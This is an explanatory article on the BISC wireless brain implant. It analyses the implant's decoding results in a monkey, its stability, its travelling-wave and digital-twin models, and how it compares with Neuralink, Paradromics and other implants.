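The *Nature Electronics* article measures the result as mutual information, the amount by which a recording reduces uncertainty about the orientation. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before the decoder receives any data, all 36 bins are equally likely, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is:

*H*(*θ*) = log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits

Here *θ* is the orientation. Some uncertainty, written *H*(*θ*|*r*), remains once the decoder has the brain's response, *r*. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

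*I*(*θ*; *r*) = *H*(*θ*) − *H*(*θ*|*r*) ≈ 2.27 bits

The decoder therefore removed 44 per cent of the uncertainty and left about 2.9 bits, equivalent to a choice among 7 or 8 equally likely bins, which together cover about 37°. The 2.27 bits it provided are slightly less than the information needed to identify one of five equally likely orientations.

The mutual information barely changed with bin size as long as the bins were no wider than 15°, according to the preprint. Finer bins raise the maximum possible score, but the decoder can't use the extra precision.

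With a new grating every 50 milliseconds, the rate is:

2.27 bits × 20 gratings a second ≈ 45 bits a second

A perfect decoder would reach 103 bits a second. Adding up the information from each grating is valid because the orientations were random, so knowing one didn't help predict the next. But the rate applies only while gratings are on the screen. Including the 0.3 seconds of steady gaze before each trial would lower it to about 38 bits a second, and including pauses between trials would lower it further.

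### Why 45 bits a second is not a communication speed

In the grating experiment, a computer chose the orientations, and the decoder recovered information that had entered the monkey's brain through its eyes. The monkey was not sending a message, so the bit rate does not measure communication. A camera pointed at the same screen could capture nearly the full 103 bits a second.

A person using a BCI has to produce the signal, usually by trying to move or speak, so the speed depends on how quickly the person can choose and form each intention, as well as on how clearly the implant records it. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* (2021) mentions a person with paralysis who used a 128-electrode surface implant to select squares on a four-by-four grid, with some bit rates above 0.8. That number and BISC's 45 measure different things, so the more than 50-fold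 difference doesn't show that BISC is that much faster.

The experiment also made decoding easier. The gratings had high contrast and always appeared in the same place, while the monkey held his eyes still. The decoder received the time each grating appeared and only had to identify one property of the grating. Each answer required 200 milliseconds of recording, so answers would arrive late even if the decoder produced 20 a second.

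The 45 bits a second is more useful as a measure of recording quality, because it shows that the chip picked up detailed, fast-changing activity through the wireless link. The recordings may contain more information about orientation than this decoder extracted.

### Two figures for the error

The team also turned each set of 36 probabilities into a single estimate using a circular mean, which treats 0° and 180° as the same orientation. An ordinary average of 1° and 179° would give 90°, even though those orientations are only 2° apart.

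The article gives the root mean squared error of these estimates as 9.1° in the text but 12.5° in the label on the accompanying histogram. This is a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight. Random guessing would give about 52°, so the decoder did well by either figure.

The mutual information offers a rough check. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* degrees, the information would be approximately:

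*I* = log₂(180 / (*σ*√(2π*e*)))

An error of 9.1° gives 2.26 bits, almost exactly the reported value, while 12.5° gives only 1.80. This favours the smaller figure but doesn't prove it, because a decoder that is usually close and occasionally far off can have a large root mean squared error and still provide more information than a calculation assuming bell-curve errors would give.

The two figures may also come from different decoders. According to the preprint, the team trained a second version to minimise the angular error instead of choosing among bins. The article's main text doesn't explain the discrepancy. The team has released its recordings and analysis scripts, so other researchers should be able to recalculate the error. Until someone does, 12.5° is the more cautious figure to quote.

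### Mapping the visual field with dots

For the second experiment, the team mapped each channel's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds. A black or white dot jumped to a random place on a grey background every 50 milliseconds. The dot was 0.51° wide, or about 9 millimetres on the screen. It moved within a square 6° on each side, mostly below and to the right of the red spot.

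The team found the receptive fields in four steps:

1. It measured how the strength of each channel's signal changed over time in a narrow band around 64 hertz.
2. For each dot position, it averaged the signal after every appearance of a dot there. The effects of earlier and later dots largely cancelled out because their positions were random.
3. It averaged the result over time to get a map of the positions that produced a response. One example channel responded to dots at the lower right about 40 to 80 milliseconds after they appeared.
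4. It fitted a smooth, two-dimensional hill, called a Gaussian, to each map and took its peak as the centre of the receptive field.

The channels over V1 had small, clear receptive fields. The channels outside V1 showed no clear pattern in these maps because the dots were too small. When the team skipped the frequency filtering, it found structured receptive fields on more channels, many of them over V4.

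The centres formed an orderly map because neighbouring parts of V1 respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. The team described each centre by its distance (eccentricity) and direction (angle) from the red spot. Eccentricity changed by about 0.17° for every millimetre across the chip.

### A quarter of the array in 16 sessions

The first maps used 256 channels about 0.44 millimetres apart. To make a denser one, the team recorded from the top-left quarter of the array at full density. Each session covered one block:

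16 sessions × 1,024 channels = 16,384 electrodes

The sessions took place from day 41 to day 48. The blocks formed a four-by-four mosaic measuring about 3.4 by 3.7 millimetres. The finished map agreed with the sparse ones.

The dense map has far more points, but they probably add little detail about position because the map of the visual field is smooth. Electrodes 28 micrometres apart should have receptive field centres that differ by only about 0.005° in eccentricity, a hundredth of the width of a dot. The team looked for a benefit from the extra density by studying travelling waves, patterns of activity that move across the cortex.

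### How far the maps moved

The team compared the receptive fields from days 36, 41 to 48, and 62. On average, the fields moved by less than 0.05° in eccentricity and less than 2.7° in angle. The angle is measured around the red spot, so the same rotation moves a field more if it is farther from the spot. At an eccentricity of 2°, which is typical of these channels, a 2.7° rotation moves a field by about 0.09°. Both shifts are much smaller than the dot.

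They look larger when converted into distances on the cortex:

0.05° ÷ 0.17° per millimetre ≈ 0.3 millimetres

If the map has about the same scale in both directions, the limit for the angle corresponds to roughly 0.55 millimetres. The results rule out a large slip of the chip, but not a shift of several electrode spacings. A shift of 0.1 millimetres would be unimportant for the sparse recordings, but it could affect a decoder that relied on fine patterns, because each electrode would then lie where one three or four places away had been.

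The shifts may come from the monkey's eyes rather than the chip. Receptive fields move with the eyes, and he could look up to 0.95° away from the spot without ending the trial. The team found that his gaze was usually much steadier than this. Averaging over thousands of dots removes the effect of random eye movements, but a small change in where he usually looked would still move the whole map.

### What the stability test leaves out

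Stable maps are good evidence that the implant kept working, stayed roughly in place and still picked up local brain activity. These recordings required a working power supply, radio link and electrodes.

The comparison covers only 26 days, from day 36 after the operation to day 62 (one line of a figure caption gives day 64). The "two months" in the article's abstract starts at the operation. The comparison therefore leaves out the early weeks, when the tissue is healing and its reaction to an implant may change quickly.

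The centres of the receptive fields could also stay exactly where they were even if every signal lost half its strength, so stable positions don't show that the signals stayed strong. The team included any channel whose fitted hill explained more than 20 per cent of the variation in its map, so even fairly noisy channels could qualify. The article's main text doesn't report how signal strength, noise or the number of usable channels changed between days 36 and 62.

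The number of usable channels is especially important for an ageing implant. *Long-Term Sheep Implantation of WIMAGINE®, a Wireless 64-Channel Electrocorticogram Recorder* (2019), a study of another surface implant, describes a dramatic fall in usable contacts on penetrating arrays over time. Some penetrating arrays have lasted much better, however. Yan and colleagues warn that surface implants may also lose signal quality over the long term because of inflammation and a capsule of connective tissue.

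A more practical test would be to train the grating decoder on one day and use it, unchanged, several weeks later. A person who relies on a BCI wants it to work each morning without a long calibration. *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface* reports that the user of the 128-electrode implant kept fairly stable control for weeks without recalibration. The main text of the BISC article reports no comparable test.

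All the long-term recordings also come from one chip in one monkey. They can't show how often implants fail, or whether a chip would stay as still in a younger animal or over a different part of the brain. Two months is short compared with the years a patient would need an implant.

### No large-scale spiking

Jung and colleagues report that their animal experiments did not demonstrate large-scale spiking activity, but a few channels may have recorded an occasional spike. The article's main text doesn't describe how the researchers searched for spikes, so it's hard to tell how many they could have missed.

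The visual results didn't depend on spikes. The receptive-field maps used a band around 64 hertz, far below the frequencies that make up most of a spike. The grating decoder received the signal in half-millisecond steps, which can represent frequencies only up to 1,000 hertz. Those steps are too coarse to preserve the shape of most spikes, although a burst of spikes might still be detectable in the signal.

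Each receptive field therefore belongs to a group of neurons near an electrode. Their combined signal keeps much of the information about orientation and position, because neighbouring neurons in V1 have similar preferences. In areas where neighbouring neurons have very different roles, pooling their activity could erase the information a decoder needs. Jung and colleagues similarly say that whether fine-scale decoding works for speech and movement will depend on how the local circuits are organised.

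## Neural networks trained on the recordings

In the published BISC experiments, the chip sent recordings to a computer, and the researchers later trained neural networks on them, each for a single task. No chatbot or language model received any brain signals, and the animal experiments didn't use stimulation, so the chip wrote nothing into the brain. The experiments were narrower than Columbia Engineering's press release, which presents BISC as a link between the brain and artificial intelligence and quotes Andreas Tolias describing "read–write communication with AI and external devices".

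The vision experiments produced three main networks:

| Network | Input | Output | Channels recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating decoder | Brain signals | Orientation of a grating | 256, spread over the array |
| Dot decoder | Waves of brain activity | Position of a dot | 1,024, packed into one patch |
| Digital twin | A photograph | Predicted response of each channel | 256, spread over the array |

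The two decoders infer what the monkey saw from its brain activity, while the digital twin predicts brain activity from an image.

### Recorded live, analysed later

During a session, the relay station sent its data over Ethernet to a Windows computer, where a program tracked the monkey's eyes, changed the images, dispensed juice and displayed the brain signals as they arrived. The program also logged events so the team could line up and analyse the data afterwards, according to Jung and colleagues' preprint. The *Nature Electronics* article reports no decoding during a session. The digital twin's data also went through a filter that needs later parts of the recording, so this processing could not have run live.

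A live version seems feasible, because an ordinary computer can run a small trained network in a fraction of a second, but the team would have to replace such filters and accept some delay. The press release's more careful statement that BISC's recordings can be "submitted to advanced machine-learning or deep-learning frameworks" fits the experiments better than the talk of a link with AI.

### How phase reveals a travelling wave

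The dot decoder relied on travelling waves of gamma activity. This activity rises and falls 30 to 90 times a second, and its phase is the point it has reached in the cycle, expressed as an angle from 0° to 360°. As a wave crosses the cortex, activity peaks slightly later at each electrode along its path, so the phase changes steadily from one electrode to the next.

The team filtered each channel to keep the gamma band, then used a calculation called the Hilbert transform to find the phase at every instant. Around each electrode, it fitted a flat slope to the phases of the electrodes within 80 micrometres:

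*θ* = *ax* + *by* + *c*

Here *θ* is the phase, *x* and *y* are an electrode's coordinates, and *c* is a constant. The phase gradient is made up of *a* and *b*, the rates at which the phase changes along *x* and *y*. The wave moves from places further ahead in the cycle towards places further behind. The fit uses circular statistics because phase returns to 0° after 360°.

If a 60-hertz wave repeated every millimetre along the cortex, the signals at neighbouring electrodes 28 micrometres apart would differ in phase by about 10°, or 0.46 milliseconds. In its 1,024-channel mode, BISC samples each channel every 0.12 milliseconds, which is fast enough to capture that delay.

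Fitting a separate slope around each electrode lets the method find curved patterns as well as straight wavefronts. Of the 16 densely recorded blocks, the one in the top-left corner of the array, over V1, had the strongest waves. The team used only this block for the rest of the analysis. Even neighboring dot positions produced different wave patterns there.

Earlier studies had measured travelling waves with electrodes millimetres or centimetres apart. The *Nature Electronics* article gives two scales for the new patterns, "a few hundred micrometres" in its introduction and "tens of micrometres" in its conclusion. The larger scale is easier to defend because the article also compares the patterns' size to that of cortical columns, small groups of neurons with similar preferences.

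A phase gradient can appear even if activity doesn't spread from one place to the next, because neurons at neighbouring sites might each respond to the dot independently, with slightly different delays. Whether the activity spreads matters for understanding the cortex, but a decoder can use the pattern in either case.

Recording individual neurons at the same time as the waves could help settle the question. *Touch-evoked traveling waves establish a translaminar spacetime code* (2025) describes flexible, semitransparent electrode grids placed on the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. A microscope can image neurons through the grid while the electrodes track the waves, but BISC's silicon and metal would block the view.

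### Locating a dot from the waves

The dot decoder had two parts. A convolutional network picked out spatial patterns in the map of waves at each moment. A transformer, a network that learns which parts of a sequence are relevant to one another, then combined the maps over time. The decoder's output was the dot's horizontal and vertical position on the screen at each moment. Language models also use transformers, but the team trained this one on brain waves.

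A session provided about 400 usable trials, each with 30 to 40 dots. The decoder was most accurate for dots near the centre of the visual field, which matches the receptive fields of the channels it used.

The article's main text doesn't compare this decoder with one that received the strength of the gamma activity or the original voltages. The waves clearly contained information about the dot's position, but they may have added little to what simpler measurements provided, since signal strength alone was enough to map the channels' receptive fields.

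### Testing the value of close spacing

To test whether electrode density helped, the team repeated the analysis with fewer electrodes from the same patch. This increased the average spacing from 27.75 micrometres to 55.5, 111 and 222. In a square patch, that corresponds to a drop from 1,024 electrodes to 256, 64 and 16.

The team first looked at five example dot positions using UMAP, a method that reduces complex data to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar points together. It then calculated a silhouette score, which is high when responses to the same dot lie close together and far from responses to other dots. Responses to different dots formed more distinct groups at higher density.

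In the main test, the dot decoder was more accurate at full resolution than at "quarter" resolution (*P* = 0.0077). If electrode density made no difference and the test's assumptions held, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1 per cent of the time. The preprint gave *P* < 0.001, which doesn't match its own test statistic, so this report uses the article's figure. The article doesn't define "quarter", which could mean a quarter of the electrodes or four times the spacing.

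A small *P* value doesn't mean a large improvement. The article's text gives no average accuracies, but the test statistic, *t*, and the number of scores in each group, *n*, allow a rough estimate of the effect in standard deviations:

*d* = *t*√(2/*n*)

| Comparison | *t* | *P* | *n* | Estimated *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of five dot positions, high against low density | 4.8 | 0.0000021 | 279 | 0.4 |
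| Dot decoding, full against quarter resolution | 2.7 | 0.0077 | 144 | 0.3 |
| Dot decoding, real against shuffled history | 2.0 | 0.046 | 144 | 0.2 |

Denser recording improved dot-decoding scores by about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score at full resolution would beat one at quarter resolution only about 59 per cent of the time.

The *P* values may be too low. The error bars show variation across cross-validation folds, which are different ways of dividing the same data into training and test sets. Folds share much of their training data, so their scores aren't independent, as an ordinary *t*-test assumes. The 144 scores might instead belong to dot positions, since a 12-by-12 grid would cover the 6° square, but they would still come from the same recordings and the same monkey. A test that paired the two scores for each fold or position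 might be more sensitive, so a better analysis could either strengthen or weaken the result. No analysis of this data can show whether the benefit would appear in a second animal or in a patch with weaker waves.

### Finer detail or less noise

Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from fine detail. More electrodes also help the network average out noise, and BISC's dense mode is its noisier one. The team could test this by averaging each group of four neighbouring electrodes into one channel, which would remove the finest detail but keep the noise reduction. If accuracy stayed the same, the extra electrodes would be useful mainly for reducing noise.

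Noise reduction is probably at least part of the answer, because fine voltage patterns fade quickly with distance, following the same formula as blurring by scar tissue. Electrodes 111 micrometres apart can resolve patterns that repeat every 222 micrometres or more. If the source lies 0.1 millimetres below the surface, any finer pattern loses at least 94 per cent of its strength before it reaches the chip. Activity in the very top of the cortex would fade less, so fine detail could still contribute.

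The comparison may also partly reflect a change in the analysis. When electrodes are 111 micrometres or more apart, none has a neighbour within 80 micrometres, so the team couldn't have fitted a slope in the same way. It must have used a wider neighbourhood or another method for the coarser maps, but it doesn't specify which in the article's main text.

### Shuffling the past

The researchers also tested whether the decoder used earlier activity. They shuffled the order of past dots and their wave patterns, then had the network locate the next dot. Accuracy fell, with *P* = 0.046, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

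The *Nature Electronics* article concludes that the waves reflect recent history as well as the current dot. Overlapping responses, like those in the grating experiment, could explain this. A network given the previous response can allow for what remains of it, and shuffling removes that information. The result therefore doesn't require the cortex to store a memory of earlier dots.

### Would density help with speech or movement?

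Studies in people support using denser grids than hospitals usually do, but the evidence does not extend to grids as dense as BISC's. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* (Duraivel and colleagues, 2023) used micro-ECoG arrays placed on the speech cortex of patients during brain surgery. Decoding was 35 per cent better than with standard electrodes, and it got worse when the researchers used fewer of the array's contacts. The contacts were 1.3 to 1.7 millimetres apart, roughly 50 to 60 times BISC's closest spacing.

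*Comparison of decoding resolution of standard and high-density electrocorticogram electrodes* (2016) found that grids with contacts 4 millimetres apart distinguished arm movements better than grids with 10-millimetre spacing. The two kinds of grid were in different patients, so differences between the patients may have affected the comparison.

BISC's sparsest setting, with channels about 0.44 millimetres apart, is finer than any of these arrays. The human studies are a good reason to try that setting on speech or motor cortex, but they can't show whether the full-density spacing of 28 micrometres would be better still. A speech decoder would probably gain more from spreading the channels over a wider area than from packing them closer together, because at full density all 1,024 cover less than a square millimetre, while the areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx extend over centimetres.

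### A digital twin of each channel

For the third network, the team showed the monkey photographs and trained a model to predict how each channel would respond. The researchers call it a digital twin. They built it as follows:

1. **Show the images.** The team took 24,075 colour photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train image-recognition systems. It set aside 75 for testing. In each of five sessions, the monkey saw 10,000 to 12,000 different photographs for 120 milliseconds each, in runs of 15 without a gap.

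2. **Reduce each response to one number.** A step called whitening removed activity that the channels had in common. The team then kept the 30 to 90 hertz band, squared the signal and averaged it from 40 to 160 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The result is the strength of gamma activity.

3. **Describe the photograph.** A copy of the image, 184 pixels on a side, went through ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs. Such a network turns pixels into features such as edges, textures and shapes. The team adjusted it further to suit the brain data. Starting with a trained network meant that the recordings didn't have to teach the model about images from scratch.

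4. **Predict each channel.** All the channels shared these features, but each had its own readout, a set of weights that determined which features and which parts of the image influenced its prediction.

5. **Test on new photographs.** The monkey saw each of the 75 test images about 40 times. The team averaged the responses and compared them with the model's predictions.

Showing 75 images 40 times each takes 200 trials of 15 images, about a fifth of the roughly 1,000 successful trials in a session. Without these repeats, the team couldn't have told a poor prediction from an unreliable brain response.

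### How well the twin predicts

The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.14, across the 144 of 256 channels whose responses to images were reliable enough to include. This suggests that the model accounted for about 48 per cent (0.69 squared) of the variation in the averaged responses.

The team chose channels by their explainable variance, the share of a channel's variation that depends on which image is on the screen. The *Nature Electronics* article describes it as the variance between repeats of one image divided by the variance across all images. That ratio would be highest for the least reliable channels. The way the team used the measure fits the usual definition, which subtracts the ratio from 1:

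explainable variance = 1 − (variance between repeats ÷ total variance)

In the selected channels, the image accounted for an average of 24 per cent of the variation in single responses. The cut-off for selection was 10 per cent. The article cites slightly higher values for single neurons, 31 per cent in V1 and 32 per cent in V4.

Averaging 40 repeats removes most of this unrelated variation. For a typical selected channel, the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach is about:

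√(0.24 / (0.24 + 0.76/40)) ≈ 0.96

The twin's 0.69 is well short of that, so the model missed roughly half the variation the images caused. The same calculation gives an expected correlation of only about 0.35 for a single showing, which is all a live system would usually have to work with.

The article describes the twin's performance as comparable to or better than similar models of single neurons in monkey V1. This is encouraging for surface recordings, but the tasks differ. A gamma signal pools the activity of many neurons, which might make it easier to predict than a single neuron's response. Much of the gamma response could also depend on something as simple as the contrast in one part of the photograph. The article's main text reports no comparison with a basic contrast model, which would show how much the deep network added.

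The twin also didn't use BISC's high density. Its recordings came from channels about 0.44 millimetres apart. Other micro-ECoG arrays could match that spacing, though with cables.

### Images made to excite a channel

A digital twin lets researchers try far more images than they could show a monkey. The team used it to create a "maximally exciting image" for each of the 144 channels. It started with a random image, calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect the predicted response, and adjusted the pixels to increase it:

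new image = old image + step size × gradient of the predicted response

Repeating this many times produces the pattern that the model predicts will excite the channel most. For channels over V1, the images were striped patches with a particular orientation, as neuroscientists would expect from earlier work on single neurons. For channels over V2 and V4, they were more complex and often contained opposing colours. The team hadn't given the model any information about which area each channel lay over, so the agreement with known anatomy is good evidence that the model learned something real about the visual system.

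The images are still predictions, and an optimiser can exploit a model's mistakes to produce an image that evokes a strong response in the model but not in the brain. The usual check is to show the images to the animal and measure the response. *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (Walker et al., 2019) reports such a test in mice, in which the synthetic images drove their target neurons strongly. The BISC article doesn't report one. An implant that stays in place for weeks would suit this test well, since researchers could train the model on one day and show its images on another.

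*Digital twin brain simulator for real-time consciousness monitoring and virtual intervention* (2025) describes a more ambitious kind of digital twin, a network that was trained on surface recordings from primates and generates brain signals. Incoming data continually update its internal state, so the simulation can follow changes in consciousness as they happen. BISC's twin predicts one number per channel for each image and is not continually updated with data from the living brain.

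### Foundation models of neural activity

A foundation model is a large network that learns from broad data and then adapts to new tasks with little extra training. Tolias's group has been building such models of the mouse visual system. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained a shared network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. The network needed little data to adapt to new mice, and it predicted responses to kinds of images it hadn't trained on, including moving dots and noise patterns.

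*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach on a much larger scale, using recordings of 3.1 million neurons from 73 mice. Its predictions kept improving as the team added data, but enlarging the network soon stopped helping. This suggests that a shortage of recordings limits such models more than network size does. Konstantin Willeke, one of the lead authors, also worked on BISC's visual recordings.

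BISC's digital twin is not yet a foundation model of the brain. Its general knowledge of images comes from ConvNeXt, but it was trained on brain activity from only one monkey. The same chip also recorded responses to gratings and dots, so the team could run a first test of the twin's generality without another operation. If the twin could predict those responses after training only on photographs, it would show some of the flexibility that Wang and colleagues found in a model trained on recordings from mice.

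Recordings from BISC could help in ways that the mouse data can't. They come from awake primates, whose visual system is much closer to ours, and the chip can record from the same patch of cortex for weeks without a cable through the skin. Every chip has the same grid of electrodes, which would make it easier to combine data from different animals. But each signal mixes the activity of many neurons, so the data can't replace recordings of individual cells.

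At full rate, BISC produces about 31 billion samples an hour, but most add little information because successive samples and neighbouring channels are often very similar. After the team reduced each response to one number, the five photograph sessions yielded roughly 11 million numbers from the selected channels. A foundation model would need recordings from many more animals, because a network trained on one monkey can't learn how brains differ.

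## Comparing BISC with other brain implants

*A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* compares BISC with other wireless implants and claims that it has more than 400 times the volumetric efficiency of its closest competitor and more than 100 times the wireless bandwidth of any other device in the comparison. The efficiency figure is arithmetically correct but covers only the part of the system inside the head. The bandwidth claim doesn't match the team's own figures for one rival, and it probably fails against a newer one.

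### Channels per cubic millimetre

Volumetric efficiency is the number of channels an implant can record at once divided by its volume. For BISC, that gives:

1,024 channels ÷ 7.2 cubic millimetres ≈ 142 per cubic millimetre

The closest competitor is Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. Its implant also has 1,024 channels, on flexible threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. The electronics and battery sit in a disc that replaces a piece of skull. Neuralink's 2020 presentation gave the disc a radius of 11.5 millimetres and a height of 8:

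π × 11.5² × 8 ≈ 3,324 cubic millimetres

1,024 channels ÷ 3,324 cubic millimetres ≈ 0.31 per cubic millimetre

BISC's figure is about 460 times higher. Both devices record the same number of channels, so the whole difference comes from volume. Neuralink's 2020 dimensions may not match the device that people now receive, but even if the company had since halved the disc's volume, BISC's figure would still be about 230 times higher.

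A table in the preprint by Jung and colleagues lists the sizes of four other devices, which give much lower figures:

| Device | Volume (mm³) | Channels at once | Channels per mm³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BISC | 7.2 | 1,024 | 142 |
| Neuralink | 3,324 | 1,024 | 0.31 |
| WAND | 17,820 | 96 | 0.005 |
| WIMAGINE | 24,622 | 64 | 0.003 |
| CorTec | 15,960 | 32 | 0.002 |
| NeuroPace | 12,375 | 4 | 0.0003 |

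A brain implant can be useful without many channels. NeuroPace's device, which doctors already use in ordinary care, treats epilepsy by detecting seizures and responding with stimulation, a task that doesn't need many channels.

### What the volume leaves out

The calculation excludes BISC's relay station, although some rival implants perform its functions inside the body. Neuralink's disc, for example, includes a battery, so it can run without a unit on the head. The BISC team excluded the station because, in its view, an implant's volume determines how invasive it is. That is reasonable for judging surgery, but someone using the device would also care about what they have to wear.

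BISC's headstage measures 75 by 75 by 45 millimetres, or about 253,000 cubic millimetres. Including it would cut BISC's figure to 0.004 channels per cubic millimetre, about 1/76 of Neuralink's. This calculation is no fairer than the first, because hardware outside the head does far less harm than the same volume inside it, but it shows that BISC gets most of its advantage by moving hardware out of the body.

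The team applies its rule inconsistently. The preprint classifies WAND, a research device for monkeys, as a headstage connected through the skin, but the comparison includes its full volume. This doesn't affect the 400-fold claim, which is based on a comparison with Neuralink's implant.

Volume is also an imperfect measure of invasiveness. Most of Neuralink's implant replaces bone, while BISC lies against the brain. Neuralink's threads add almost nothing to the implant's volume, but they pierce the cortex.

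The project's publicity claims that BISC occupies less than a thousandth of the space of a conventional device, and Neurotech Reports, a trade publication, repeats the claim. BISC has a volume of 7.2 cubic millimetres. The claim holds for the CorTec, WIMAGINE and NeuroPace devices, which are about 1,700 to 3,400 times as large, but not for Neuralink's, which is 460 times as large.

### Is the radio 100 times faster?

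BISC's radio sends 108 million bits a second. The preprint's table gives data rates for only two of the five rivals, WIMAGINE (0.45 million bits a second) and WAND (1.96 million). BISC is about 240 times as fast as WIMAGINE but only 55 times as fast as WAND. The claim of "over 100 times" would be true of WAND only if its data rate were lower than the preprint's figure.

The table has no data rate for Neuralink but lists its link as Bluetooth Low Energy, which usually carries at most 2 million bits a second. Neuralink's chip takes ten-bit samples from each channel 20,000 times a second:

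1,024 channels × 20,000 samples × 10 bits ≈ 205 million bits a second

That is about 100 times what the link can carry, so the implant has to discard or compress most of the data before sending it. It can, for example, transmit only when a spike occurs. BISC sends every sample, which suits research better. A record of the spikes may be enough to move a cursor, so a faster radio wouldn't necessarily help with that.

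The comparison also omits Paradromics, a Texas company whose Connexus implant now has a human user. A lead runs under the skin from the electrodes to a transceiver in the chest, and Paradromics describes a near-infrared light link from the transceiver to a unit the user wears. *Connexus Direct Data Interface*, an entry in the online directory BCI Intel, lists that link's speed as 100 million bits a second. If that is right, BISC's link is only about 8 per cent faster.

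BISC still has an advantage over Connexus, because it reaches this speed from a chip on the brain, without a lead or a second implant. Live in the Future, a technology website, points out that Connexus's lead must survive years of head and neck movement. But Connexus's transceiver is in the chest, where it doesn't heat the brain.

### Large arrays before BISC

An earlier system, Argo, also had 65,536 channels. Paradromics and academic partners described it in 2020 as a laboratory system that connected platinum-iridium microwires to an amplifier chip. Argo could record from all its channels at once, sampling each more than 32,000 times a second. BISC has 65,536 electrodes but can record from at most 1,024 of them at a time.

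Argo sent its data through cables at about 26 billion bits a second, 240 times BISC's rate. It also recorded individual neurons, and in rats the researchers detected 791 of them with 1,300 microwires. Argo's size and wiring made it unsuitable as an implant for daily life, so BISC's advance was to put so many electrodes on a small wireless device.

Surface grids for people have also grown. *Human brain mapping with multithousand-channel PtNRGrids* (Tchoe and colleagues, 2022) described wired grids with up to 2,048 contacts, twice as many as BISC can record from at once. In 2024, surgeons in New York placed four arrays from the company Precision Neuroscience on one patient's brain, totalling 4,096 electrodes over about 8 square centimetres. Covering that area would take about 16 BISC arrays, each half a square centimetre.

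These comparisons make BISC's electrode count less impressive. Its electrodes are much closer together than those in the human grids, but the evidence that this helps comes from one small patch of one monkey's visual cortex.

### The main rivals in late 2026

The table compares BISC with five devices that companies are testing or selling. The numbers of people are the latest dated figures and may have grown since.

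| Device | Position of electrodes | Channels at once | Connection | People | Main use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BISC | On the cortex | 1,024 | Radio to a worn headstage | None in the 2025 article | Decoding in animals |
| Neuralink | In the cortex | 1,024 | Bluetooth, with a battery in the implant | More than 30 (November 2026) | Cursor control and typing |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | 421 per module | Infrared to a worn unit | First long-term user (June 2026) | Speech and text |
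| Precision Neuroscience | On the cortex | 1,024 per array | Wires | 37 (April 2025) | Mapping the brain during surgery |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel | 16 | Wireless, through an implanted unit | 10 (2025) | Selecting items on a screen |
| CorTec Brain Interchange | On the cortex | 32 | Infrared, with wireless power | First user (July 2025) | Stroke rehabilitation trial |

Neuralink has the most experience with long-term wireless use. Its first user received the implant in January 2024. Seven people in Britain received it between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. This late-stage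 study, which could support an application to sell the device, is for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the body. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists active studies of robotic-arm control and speech, and a planned study of vision.

Paradromics is at an earlier stage. Each Connexus module is smaller than a dime and rests on the brain, with 421 microwires extending into the cortex. Surgeons in Michigan implanted the first long-term device in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Neuralink finally has a real rival* reports that doctors will follow the patient for six years. In October, the FDA let the company recruit from across the United States instead of only within a four-hour drive of its three study hospitals, according to Paradromics. Like BISC, Connexus draws power from a unit outside the body.

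Precision's array is the closest to BISC in form. It is a thin film that lies on the cortex, and surgeons can slide it through a slit in the skull less than a millimetre wide. BISC's designers hope to adopt a similar operation. Unlike BISC, Precision's film needs wires to the outside, and its 2025 clearance in the United States allows it to stay in place for at most 30 days. However, Precision has far more experience in people.

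Synchron's 16-electrode Stentrode can be implanted without opening the skull. Doctors thread it through the jugular vein to a blood vessel near the motor cortex. This is easier on the patient than brain surgery, but the vessel wall separates the electrodes from the brain, and the electrodes can go in only a few places.

CorTec's device records from the surface and can also stimulate the brain. Surgeons in Seattle implanted the first one in a person in July 2025, in a trial testing whether stimulation can help people recover movement after a stroke. The preprint's table, which lists the device as tested in sheep, is now out of date. BISC's developers have not yet published a stimulation experiment, even in animals.

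Surface implants with fewer channels can record a cleaner signal. WIMAGINE, a French implant with 64 electrodes that are larger than BISC's, has about 1 microvolt of noise between 0.5 and 300 hertz. BISC's noise is below 5 microvolts in its quieter mode, though over a wider range, up to 1,000 hertz. WIMAGINE also records slow signals that BISC filters out. In a 2019 trial, a man with tetraplegia used WIMAGINE implants to control an exoskeleton, so BISC's higher channel count doesn't guarantee better control of a device.

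### What people can do with implants

The most striking results in people come from penetrating electrodes. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and severe paralysis, can speak through an experimental implant from the BrainGate research programme, as Cassella described in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (2026). Software turns his attempts to speak into words. Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026) reports that he can talk this way for twelve hours at a stretch. His implant has 256 electrodes across four arrays, a quarter as many as BISC can record from at once.

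In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first Connexus user had spoken in real time in her own words, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. The company quotes two responses that the system decoded correctly, but it gives no error rate for a larger set of sentences. The woman still has some natural speech, though people outside her family struggle to understand it.

Neuralink users have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an article on the fan site Tesla North. The article also describes a medical student who uses the implant for up to 17 hours a day. Sessions that long would be difficult with BISC's current headstage and its cable.

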